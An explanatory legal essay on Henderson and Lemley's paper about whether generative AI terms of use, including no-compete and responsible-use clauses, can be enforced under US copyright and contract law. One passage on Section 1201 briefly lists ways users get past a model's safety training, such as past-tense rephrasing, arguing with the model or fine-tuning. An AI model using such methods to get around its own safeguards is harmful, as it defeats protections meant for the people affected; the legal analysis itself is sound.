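# Henderson and Lemley on whether AI terms of use can be enforced

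## What do AI terms of use forbid, and what does the paper claim about them?

Terms of use are the conditions a company attaches to a product. Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, attach them to their services, the underlying models and the models' output. Some protect the developer's business, for instance by barring customers from using a chatbot's answers to build a rival chatbot. Others forbid harmful uses such as fraud, harassment or election interference. In policy debates, companies present such terms as working safeguards against misuse, and it is easy to assume that a court would enforce them.

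In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that nobody should assume AI terms of use are enforceable under United States law. They think developers probably own no copyright in the things they are trying to control, and that most of the legal tools for controlling those things either depend on copyright or conflict with it.

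Henderson and Lemley (2024) posted a preprint in December 2024, and the *Indiana Law Journal* published the finished article in 2025 with the same thesis. The journal version adds events of early 2025, above all the accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs. It also narrows the preprint's claim that licences depend on copyright for their enforceability, applying it only to open-source licences. This leaves more room for a licence to bind someone as an ordinary contract.

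### Weights, outputs and distillation

The model at the centre of a generative AI system consists largely of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start as random values, and during training a program gradually adjusts them so that the model predicts its training data more accurately. For a language model, that data is mostly text from the internet, books and other digital sources. Since weights are only numbers, separate software has to carry out the arithmetic. Anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software fairly easily, so having the weights is, for practical purposes, equivalent to having the model.

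Some developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose weights the public can download. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their main products and let users query these closed-weight models through a website or a programming interface. The difference largely determines what a developer can do about misuse without going to court. A closed-weight developer can monitor accounts and close them. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips on behalf of a political action committee supporting him. An open-weight developer has no accounts to close, so it can only look for misuse and then seek a legal remedy.

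Even when a model's weights are private, other developers can copy its abilities through distillation. They send the model a large number of prompts, record the answers and train another model on them. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca by training one of Meta's Llama models on answers they had collected from an OpenAI model. Henderson and Lemley say that Alpaca's output resembled ChatGPT's, though Alpaca was much smaller. The project used Meta's weights and OpenAI's outputs, the two things that terms of use try to control. Many others have since built datasets in the same way, some with names that openly refer to GPT, such as "GPT4All", and training on the output of stronger models has become a major line of research.

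### No-compete terms

A no-compete term forbids using a model or its outputs to build a competing model or product. Developers want one to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and so avoids part of the high cost of training a leading model. Henderson and Lemley are unsympathetic because these companies trained on other people's content, often without permission, and now want to stop anyone from doing the same to them. The authors collected the relevant clauses from eight developers, in versions dating mostly from 2023 to early 2025.

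| Developer and product | Weights | What the user may not do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT | closed | "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Anthropic | closed | "develop any products or services that compete with our Services" |
| Google, Gemini | closed | "develop models that compete with the Services" |
| Midjourney | closed | use the service for "developing or offering competitive products or services" |
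| Microsoft, Copilot | closed | use the service or its data "to create, train or improve" any other AI service |
| Meta, Llama 2 | open | use the model or its output "to improve any other large language model" |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | open | use the model or its output to improve "any foundational generative AI model" |
| Cohere, Aya Expanse | open | generate "synthetic data outputs for commercial purposes" |

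These clauses differ in scope. OpenAI's covers only models that compete with its own, while Microsoft's covers every other AI service, competitor or not. Anthropic's treats training any machine-learning model as competition. Meta and Stability AI made an exception for models that users derive from Meta's or Stability AI's own models. Google and Midjourney restrict what a customer does with the service, while OpenAI, Meta and Stability AI restrict what happens to the output, which a user can publish and someone else can then use. Four of the five closed-weight developers also ban reverse engineering, automated extraction or both.

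These restrictions on output are odd because the same companies give the output to the user. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the user owns the output, and OpenAI transfers to the user all its right, title and interest in it, "if any". A few paragraphs earlier, the user promises not to develop competing models with it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) combine a similar transfer, also qualified by "if any", with a similar ban. That qualification is a sensible legal precaution if Henderson and Lemley are right about ownership.

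Meta has changed its terms the most since the clauses in the table. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned training other models on Llama's outputs, but Meta has allowed it with attribution since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Meta replaced the ban with a rule that anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create or improve a model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* both keep this rule. It is much easier for developers to follow than a ban, but the legal change is smaller than it looks, because a company that dictates a model's name because of the text the model learned from is still claiming control over that text.

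OpenAI has moved the other way. Its consumer clause is unchanged, and it allows business customers a "Permitted Exception". Under its *Business terms* (2023), these customers could train classifiers that they did not distribute and could fine-tune OpenAI's own models. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, add a much more detailed section on training. It forbids using OpenAI models or outputs to supply training material for models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own. "Training material" includes tasks, grading rubrics, scores, rankings and the selection of data. The ban covers people who do such work for someone else and never train a model themselves, and it covers outputs first obtained for another purpose, such as an evaluation.

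OpenAI also gives a reason unrelated to competition, which is that a model trained on its outputs may acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. This concern is real, but it also applies to models that do not compete with OpenAI, and the ban covers only those that do. OpenAI could answer that a substitute for its own models is likely to be a capable general-purpose system, where missing safeguards matter most. The company now defends a no-compete term as a responsible-use term, and a court may have to decide whether to treat it as a limit on competition or a rule for responsible use.

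Anthropic's consumer terms repeat the earlier clause and add a ban on reselling the service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a document about preventing harm, also forbids training an AI model on the company's outputs without permission, whether or not the model competes with Anthropic's. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* had the same wording in April 2025 as in Henderson and Lemley's survey. ConductAtlas's *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary of the 2026 terms, still lists a ban on developing competing models.

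### Responsible-use terms

Responsible-use terms forbid harmful uses. Henderson and Lemley grant that the case for these terms is stronger. OpenAI has caught foreign adversaries using its systems for influence operations, and people have altered openly available image generators to produce intimate images of others without their consent. Technical safeguards do not stop all misuse. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so a legal threat may be nearly the only way left to deter misuse.

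Henderson and Lemley compared the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which overlap heavily. The policies prohibit illegal activity, abuse, incitement to violence, breaches of privacy, sexually explicit material and harm to minors. OpenAI told users "Don't compromise the privacy of others", and Meta prohibited "[i]mpersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right". Some of the companies also banned academic dishonesty, election interference, and medical, legal or financial advice without a professional's supervision. Henderson and Lemley also list Meta's naming rule among these restrictions, though it has more to do with credit than with harm.

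Much of what these policies prohibit is already a crime or a civil wrong. Child sexual abuse material, for example, is illegal regardless of the licence. But the policies also prohibit many lawful uses, for which the developer's term may be the only rule. The clearest case is political campaigning. Anthropic's policy in 2024 had a section headed "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections". After users complained that the rule hindered legitimate research and writing, Anthropic replaced its blanket ban on political content with narrower rules against deceptive or disruptive uses, as Neowin reported in *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying outright. It also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which includes the work of outside researchers who look for flaws without asking first. Anthropic now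 forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards its own models. Each company sets its own rules and revises them often. OpenAI's change log records five revisions of its usage policies between February 2023 and October 2026.

Governments have nevertheless begun to rely on such terms. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked in 2024 about the risks of open-weight models, Meta cited the Llama 2 acceptable use policy in its answer. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers who license their systems to bind licensees by contract to preserve the systems' ability to label AI-generated content. The effect of that requirement depends on whether the contracts can be enforced.

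### The thesis, and the missing lawsuits

Henderson and Lemley first argue that model weights and outputs are largely uncopyrightable, so it is unclear whether a developer has anything to license. They then examine what this means for the other legal claims a developer might bring. State-law claims, including contract claims, may fail because of copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces certain state-law claims. Two federal statutes, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (which protects digital locks on copyrighted works) and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (an anti-hacking law), offer limited help. A contract also binds only the people who made it, not a stranger who finds a model's outputs online. They consider no-compete terms the weakest. Finally, they advise that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to prohibit, and that policymakers should not rely on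 private terms that no court has tested.

The word "mirage" in the title is stronger than most of the paper's claims. Henderson and Lemley call enforceability "questionable" and describe enforcement as an uphill battle. They accept that some terms may be enforceable against a user who actually agreed to them, and that a narrow responsible-use term, far removed from copying, has the best chance. They think no-compete terms are bad policy and would be glad to see them fail, but they regret that some efforts to restrain harmful uses may fail too.

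When the paper was published, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction under these terms. Developers had suspended accounts, and the two had personally seen companies threaten to enforce the terms. Meta had sent copyright takedown requests to sites with unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the requests. Henderson and Lemley find it especially telling that no developer sued the many people who made non-consensual intimate images with open models such as Stable Diffusion, even though the licences for these models almost universally contain terms that would prohibit such images. In August 2024, however, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that misused open models.

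Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers have held back from suing because their legal position is weak. They point out that cost is a poor explanation for some of the largest companies in the world. But the lack of suits is weak evidence of legal doubt, because developers may have other reasons not to sue. A closed-weight developer can close an account at once and at little legal risk, and people who misuse an open-weight model may be hard to identify or unable to pay damages. Some disputes would also never appear on a public docket. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, send most claims to arbitration, though the company keeps the right to ask a court to stop abuse of its services. The public record therefore can't show whether developers doubted their case or had no need to sue, so the argument has to rest on legal analysis.

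## Do developers own copyright in the weights and outputs they license?

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy a work, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. A licence is permission to do some of these things. If a software company lets people copy its program for noncommercial purposes only, a business that copies it for profit infringes the copyright. The company can ask for an injunction and, if it registered the work in time, for damages without proving any loss. It can also sue infringers who never agreed to its terms, because copyright binds everyone.

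Courts distinguish between a licence's conditions, which limit the permission itself, and its covenants, which are promises that come with it. Breaking a condition can be copyright infringement, while breaking a covenant is only breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a hobbyist had released free model-railway software under a licence that required anyone who distributed a modified version to credit the source and describe the changes. A company ignored these terms, and the Federal Circuit held that they were enforceable copyright conditions. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a ban on bots that play a video game automatically. The Ninth Circuit treated the ban as a covenant, because a breach infringes copyright only if it has some connection with the owner's exclusive rights. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

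So even a developer that clearly owned the copyright would have trouble using it to enforce some AI terms of use. Meta's rule about putting "Llama" in a model's name resembles the condition in *Jacobsen*, since it applies when someone distributes a modified model. A ban on political campaigning is closer to the ban on bots, because campaigning isn't an act that copyright reserves to the owner. Many responsible-use terms would probably be covenants for the same reason.

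Henderson and Lemley mention this distinction only in a footnote, because they doubt that developers have a copyright to license. They consider four things a developer might claim to own: the outputs, the weights, the training data and the system code (the software that trains or runs the model).

### Outputs

US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2023 the Copyright Office announced that it would not register material that a machine had produced without creative input from a person. The Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare, the system determines the rhymes and the words. The Office registered the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn* as a compilation but refused to protect its individual AI-generated images. In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Office kept this approach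 and concluded that, with current systems, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be an author.

The courts have so far agreed with the Copyright Office. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its author. Henderson and Lemley cite the trial court's 2023 decision against him, which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal leaves the appeals court's opinion standing but is not a ruling on the question, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026). The case was also an easy one because Thaler had named the machine as the sole author, so it settles little about people who rework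 an output by hand or direct the AI in detail.

Whether users own the copyright in outputs is uncertain, but the developer's claim is weaker than the user's because the developer doesn't know what the prompt will be. Henderson and Lemley conclude that if anyone owns an output, it is the user, and that the developer could at most receive a licence from the user.

Developers also transfer to users whatever rights they have in outputs, and Google claims no rights in the outputs of its open-weight Gemma models. Some of these transfers are conditional. Anthropic's is "[s]ubject to your compliance with our Terms", and Midjourney requires companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy one of two subscription plans before they own their images. In theory, a conditional transfer could work like a condition in a licence. A user who broke the terms would never receive the copyright, so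 the developer could sue for infringement, provided it had a copyright in the output to begin with.

A startup called Ross trained a competitor to Westlaw, a legal research service, on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that the trial court rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission, mainly because Ross was building a substitute. The Third Circuit has also ruled against Ross, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court specified that the case did not involve generative AI. No-compete terms try to prevent the same thing, training a rival on someone else's text. But OpenAI is in a weaker position than Westlaw, because human editors wrote the headnotes and ChatGPT's answers aren't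 written by humans.

### Weights

Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. A developer chooses the data and the method, but training sets the weights automatically. For example, researchers who want a model to take a particular political viewpoint can train it on texts that express that viewpoint until it tends to answer accordingly, but they never choose the value of any particular weight. They have no more control over the weights than a user has over the answer to a prompt, and perhaps less. Researchers can edit some specific behaviours directly, but a model learns most of its behaviour automatically. Henderson and Lemley therefore think that copyright does not protect weights "in most cases".

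They also argue that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", so courts have refused to protect purely functional parts of software. In a related argument about free speech, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026), writes that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve only as instructions for a machine.

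Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), the Third Circuit held that copying object code can infringe copyright even though people can't read it. An obvious objection is that weights should get the same protection, because they are also unreadable instructions for a machine, and people who download a model copy the whole file rather than some functional detail. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code still contains the programmer's expression because a compiler translates something a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

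Being functional can't by itself disqualify model weights from copyright, because object code is just as functional and copyright protects it. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as instructions that a computer uses "to bring about a certain result". Lemley and his co-author A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, acknowledge that this definition seems to cover weights that generate a copyrighted output. But they rely little on the definition because the Act never connects it to the rules on what copyright protects or what counts as infringement.

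One common reason for refusing copyright in functional code is also weaker for model weights. When there are only a few ways to do a job, a copyright in one of them comes close to a monopoly on the job itself. But training the same model twice from different random starting values produces different weights with much the same behaviour, so a copyright in one set would not stop anyone from training another. The better objection is that nobody chose the numbers to express anything, which is again a question of authorship.

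Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, call it an open question whether choosing the data and training method is enough to make someone an author. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) raises much the same obstacles as Henderson and Lemley, but adds that the law sets no inherent limit on the form a program can take, and that people may still have high-level control over the result. Neither source claims that developers own copyright in their weights.

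A developer's best precedent is probably *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). The Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had made the image, because the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and the light. A developer that spends months selecting data and adjusting a chatbot's tone could argue that it makes similar choices. But Sarony's choices were visible in the picture, while a developer's are visible in how the model behaves and not in the weights, which are what people actually copy. A way of behaving also looks more like a "system" or "method of operation" than a work of authorship.

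Henderson and Lemley probably have the better argument, but they argue by analogy. Thaler's case and the Office's guidance concern pictures and text, and Thaler claimed no creative role in making his picture. A developer could give a court detailed evidence of what its staff decided and why. It would have the best chance with a small model whose makers had selected the data by hand or edited many of the weights directly.

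### Training data

A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, but other people own most of that data. The United States also has no separate right in databases. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that copyright protects a compilation only if its selection or arrangement shows some creativity. Even then, copyright doesn't protect the facts inside. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and filter it automatically. Henderson and Lemley don't think taking everything available on the internet is a creative selection. They say copyright might at most protect deliberate, individual decisions about what to filter out.

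A copyright in the dataset would not give the developer control of the model either. A new work counts as a derivative of an older one only if the two are substantially similar, and a file of weights looks nothing like a collection of web pages. Developers have relied on this rule themselves. When authors claimed that Meta's Llama models were infringing derivative works of their books, the judge called the theory "nonsensical".

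The exception is text that a model has memorised. Henderson and Lemley imagine a developer that writes a text, makes the model memorise it and then argues that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. They call this technically dubious, but Lemley's later work with Cooper makes it look more feasible. In experiments that Lemley and Cooper describe, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce all or much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost word for word with minimal prompting. Given 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from one of these books, the model had a better than 95% chance of continuing with exactly the next 50. Thousands of attempts to extract another novel, *Sandman Slim*, produced no significant part of the text. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy of a work in a model only if it is straightforward to extract, and a developer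 could design a planted text to meet that condition.

Even so, the developer would own only the planted text, and courts have resisted attempts to use a small protected element to control the unprotected material around it. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), the Seventh Circuit refused to let the owner of a copyrighted database program block access to the public property data stored in it.

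A bigger problem for developers is that the argument would hurt them in other lawsuits. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI. If a model contains copies of books, then making the model or downloading its weights infringes copyright unless fair use excuses it, even if nobody ever asks for the text. OpenAI has told one court that ChatGPT's alleged reproduction of *New York Times* articles was "highly anomalous", so it would be awkward for OpenAI to tell another court that its models store text. Developers of open-weight models may be especially exposed, because anyone can test the weights for memorised books. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, add that open projects which document their data sources help plaintiffs build a case.

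The law on memorised copies is unsettled. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The Munich decision is under appeal. US courts have not decided the question. The Copyright Office said in its 2025 report on AI training that anything the weights contain is a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper object that it cited no supporting case. Lemley has represented defendants in the suits against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, and had no clients as of July 2026.

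If courts find that weights contain copies of memorised text, this gives the developer no copyright claim unless it wrote that text. Meta, for example, does not own the copyright in the *Harry Potter* passages inside Llama.

### System code and open-weight licences

The developer's most plausible copyright claim is to the system code, because programmers write it. Kluwer Copyright Blog calls the file that runs a model a classic piece of software. A developer could let people use this code only if they follow the developer's terms. But such code is easy to replace, and many existing programs can run the same weights. If a developer made weights that worked only with its own code, other programmers would probably work out how to write a substitute. Henderson and Lemley think *Google v. Oracle* (2021) would protect them. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of part of the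 Java programming interface was fair use.

This is a serious problem for open-weight licences. An open-source licence works because copying the software requires the owner's permission, which ends if the user breaks the conditions. If there is no copyright in the weights, anyone who has them needs no permission to copy them, and the developer has nothing to withdraw. The licence may still bind someone as a contract, and the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion ask users to accept the terms.

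Whether a developer holds a valid copyright matters most when people pass models on. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, that some copies have altered terms or none, and that third-party websites offer Stable Diffusion without showing any terms. If the copyright were valid, the developer could still enforce the licence, because every new copy would need the owner's permission. Without a valid copyright, a person who downloads an unofficial copy has neither agreed to any terms nor infringed copyright. Henderson and Lemley give no figures for how often models lose their licence terms in this way.

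Meta's abandoned takedown notices for Llama nearly led to a court test of whether it owned copyright in the model. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the sender of a notice must state a good-faith belief that the material infringes copyright. If the person who posted it files a formal objection, the host generally restores the material unless the sender sues within about two weeks. Meta sent notices in March 2023, so it was at least willing to assert a copyright in Llama. If it had persisted against people who formally objected, it would have had to defend that copyright before a judge. Meta may have given up because it doubted the copyright, or because a lawsuit could not have removed the many copies already online.

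### Section 1201

Developers might also try Section 1201 of the same Act, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as encryption or passwords, and to make or sell tools for doing so. For measures that prevent copying rather than access, it forbids only making or selling the tools. Neither rule fits the usual breach of AI terms of use, because people who use a chatbot or download open weights don't bypass any technical measure to get the output or the weights.

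A developer could argue that its model's safety training is an access control, because the model stores copyrighted works and has been trained to refuse to reproduce them. A user who tricks the model into answering would then have bypassed that control. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such training qualifies. Users can get around it by putting a request in the past tense, by arguing with the model or by customising the model with the developer's own tools, sometimes without meaning to. Under the statute, getting past an access control must also require the copyright owner's authority. A developer that trained on novels without permission can hardly claim to be protecting them on the novelists' behalf, and making the argument would mean admitting that its model stores the novels.

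In 2024, the Copyright Office rejected the theory that getting around a model's safeguards violates section 1201. Researchers and the Department of Justice had asked for an exemption so that people who test AI systems for flaws would not risk liability under that section. The Office therefore found the exemption unnecessary.

*MDY v. Blizzard* is slightly more promising for developers. The Ninth Circuit held a bot's maker liable under section 1201 for evading Blizzard's detection software, even though players who used the bot did not infringe copyright. But Blizzard's software controlled access to a copyrighted game. If a thief broke the encryption on a closed-weight model, the developer would still have to show that the encryption controlled access to a copyrighted work, such as the developer's own source code.

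## Can a contract restrict what copyright leaves free?

A developer without a copyright can still sue for breach of contract, because people can promise not to do things the law otherwise allows. The developer must show that the user agreed to the terms and that federal law allows a court to enforce them. Henderson and Lemley think developers can easily meet the first requirement but will often fail the second.

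### Agreeing to the terms

US courts treat online agreements differently depending on how the user accepts them. Courts generally enforce clickwrap agreements, which require the user to click to accept the terms. They generally don't enforce browsewrap agreements, which are posted somewhere on a site and are meant to bind anyone who uses it. A sign-in-wrap puts a notice near the login or sign-up button saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, placed sign-in-wraps somewhere between the other two and refused to enforce the one in that case.

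Henderson and Lemley note that ChatGPT uses a sign-in-wrap and that Anthropic requires people to accept its terms before opening a Claude account. They concede that the legal standard is low and that any developer that falls short could easily meet it. Lemley has argued elsewhere that such agreements aren't contracts in any traditional sense, but few courts share his view.

Even a browsewrap can bind someone who knows about it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the social media company X sued Bright Data, a business that scrapes websites (copies their data automatically) and sells the data. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that X's terms bound Bright Data, which had known about them and kept scraping. A rival AI company would also struggle to deny knowing that OpenAI forbids competitors to train on its outputs. But the wording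 of the terms matters too. Earlier in 2024, another judge in the same district rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data because Meta's terms did not cover collecting public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in to an account.

### Express preemption

Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are "equivalent" to a copyright owner's exclusive rights, if they concern works within "the subject matter of copyright". Contract law is state law, so a defendant can argue that the section displaces a claim for breaking a promise not to copy something. Most courts ask whether the state-law claim has an extra element, something beyond copying that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Proof that the defendant copied knowingly doesn't meet this test, and courts disagree about whether the defendant's promise does.

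In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a database of telephone listings with a licence that limited buyers to noncommercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. The court reasoned that a copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only its parties, so the two are not equivalent. On this reasoning almost every contract claim avoids express preemption, although the court declined to say that all of them do.

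The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of breaching its terms by taking its transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control the reproduction and adaptation of copyrighted material, which the Act already governs.

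*ProCD* is a published decision and binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. *Genius* is a summary order, which does not bind later panels of the Second Circuit, though that court had used similar reasoning in a published case, *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems* (2019). The Supreme Court declined to hear Genius's appeal in 2023. Other circuits have added to the disagreement. McCabe cites the Federal Circuit's decision in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), which enforced a licence term against reverse engineering despite a dissenting judge's warning that this would nullify fair use.

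Henderson and Lemley say that the Second, Sixth and "perhaps" the Ninth Circuit reject *ProCD*. The Ninth matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Even "perhaps" seems to overstate the Ninth's opposition to *ProCD*. In 2017 the law professor Guy Rub listed it among the circuits where copyright does not preempt contracts. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, he refers to "a host of Ninth Circuit cases" that rejected express preemption as a defence to contract claims. A defendant in California would therefore probably rely on conflict preemption instead.

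### Conflict preemption

Conflict preemption displaces state law that contradicts federal law or obstructs its purposes, even if the state-law right is not equivalent to a federal one. Judge Alsup applied it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. Under X's terms, users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X publish the posts but gives it no right to stop others from copying them. X tried to obtain that right through a separate clause against scraping, while selling access to the same data by subscription.

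The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave three reasons why this conflicted with the Copyright Act:

1. X would be exercising a right to exclude others that belonged to its users.
2. People who wanted to make fair use of posts would need X's permission and would have to pay for it.
3. X would control material that Congress had left unprotected, such as user names, likes and short comments.

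Alsup contrasted X's standard terms, which apply to hundreds of millions of people, with a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate. He also said that a state-law claim could survive if it protected an interest outside copyright, such as users' privacy. But X was willing to let others copy the posts if they paid.

This is a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other judges, even in the same district. Eric Goldman's blog describes it as one of very few decisions to apply conflict preemption to contracts of this kind, and the law firm Skadden (2024) considered it arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. An appeal is unlikely. In June 2025 the two companies told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, according to MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025).

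Before then, Alsup had limited the effect of his own ruling in a second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, from November 2024. He again held that copyright law preempted the claims about copying and selling data. But he let X pursue contract claims about how Bright Data got access, after X alleged that scrapers used fake accounts and overloaded its servers. An AI developer could frame a distillation case the same way, by complaining about fake accounts and evaded usage limits and saying as little as possible about what the rival did with the model's answers.

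It is also unclear whether conflict preemption is available in circuits that follow *ProCD*. Henderson and Lemley say that the Seventh Circuit never ruled on it, even though the parties had briefed it. McCabe reads *ProCD* as holding that such contracts do not conflict with federal copyright policy. The opinion gives some support to both readings. The court said that enforcing licences like ProCD's would not interfere with national objectives, but it said so while interpreting section 301(a). A defendant in the Seventh Circuit could still raise conflict preemption, but would have to argue that this passage did not decide the issue.

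These are United States doctrines. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's “The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use”* explains that preemption isn't relevant in India, where a user would instead argue that a no-compete term is void as contrary to public policy under section 23 of the Indian Contract Act. Some other countries have legislated on the question. Hansen, Xu and Samberg, in *Contractual Override*, point out that the United States has no clear statute that stops contracts from overriding users' rights under copyright law, so American defendants must rely on preemption.

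### Material that copyright does not protect

Henderson and Lemley's claim that copyright does not protect most model weights and outputs is hard to reconcile with another of their main claims, that copyright law can preempt AI terms of use. Express preemption applies only to works within the subject matter of copyright, so a developer could reply that if copyright law doesn't cover its model, copyright law can't override its contracts either.

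Henderson and Lemley answer that facts and ideas fall within copyright's subject matter even though copyright leaves them free for anyone to use. Courts have often held that the Copyright Act therefore preempts state-law claims over them, and the Sixth Circuit adopted this rule in *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001). The reason is that Congress left this material unprotected for the public's benefit, and a state-law right over it would undo that choice. In his November 2024 order, Alsup applied the rule to X's lists of followers. X had argued that the lists were too unoriginal for copyright and that its claims over them therefore could not be preempted.

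The Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004). It held that ideas fall outside the subject matter of copyright, so the Act did not preempt a claim for wrongfully taking the plaintiff's idea. Henderson and Lemley say that *Dunlap* contradicts the statute and the Eleventh Circuit's own earlier decision about an uncopyrightable database, and they hope that courts will ignore it. There is a good chance that courts in that circuit will, because a later panel must follow an earlier one when their decisions conflict.

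But a developer has a better argument than *Dunlap*. Section 301(a) applies to "works of authorship", and a developer can argue that AI outputs aren't works of authorship because they have no human author. The cases about facts and ideas don't settle this, because they usually involve material a person wrote. A court could reply that an essay is the kind of thing copyright covers, however it was produced. The Ninth Circuit asks only whether the material fits a copyrightable category "in a broad sense". Weights are harder to fit into such a category because they don't resemble any traditional kind of work.

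Conflict preemption doesn't depend on those words in the statute, but it raises a similar problem. In *Goldstein v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court let California punish people who copied sound recordings that federal law did not then protect. The Court reasoned that Congress had left the subject alone rather than deciding that anyone could copy those recordings. A developer could argue the same about AI outputs, which Congress can hardly have considered when it passed the Copyright Act in 1976. Henderson and Lemley's answer works well for facts, which Congress deliberately left free, but it is less certain for machine-written text and least certain for weights.

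### Which terms are most likely to survive

Henderson and Lemley think copyright law is most likely to preempt no-compete terms. They see *Genius* as almost the same situation as distillation, since in both a company uses its terms to stop a competitor from copying text the company doesn't own. They also think all of Alsup's objections apply, because a no-compete term gives the developer control over uncopyrightable text, restricts users even though the developer has told them they own their outputs, and removes any fair use defence.

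The comparison with *Genius* is weaker than Henderson and Lemley suggest. Genius objected to Google's copying and displaying its transcriptions, while OpenAI lets users copy, publish and sell its outputs and forbids only certain purposes. Copyright also gives nobody a general right to stop a competing model, which is rarely a derivative work of its training data. So a ban on building a rival model may not be "equivalent" to any right in the Copyright Act. That would help the developer against express preemption but hurt it under conflict preemption, because the contract would restrict people more than a real copyright could.

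Henderson and Lemley's main policy argument is about fairness. They see an "uncomfortable asymmetry" in companies that defend their own training as fair use, even where it may breach websites' terms, and then forbid competitors to train on their outputs. The comparison became stronger after they wrote, when Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use.

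A developer can hold both positions without contradicting itself, because someone who may copy a text under copyright law can still promise not to. A fair use defense may also be weaker for a direct rival, as it was for Ross against Westlaw. The asymmetry matters more to a developer deciding whether to sue, because a company that scrapes the web benefits if copyright law preempts other sites' terms, and a lawsuit over its own terms could lead a court to rule on that question. If the company won, the ruling would strengthen the contract claims that websites could bring against it.

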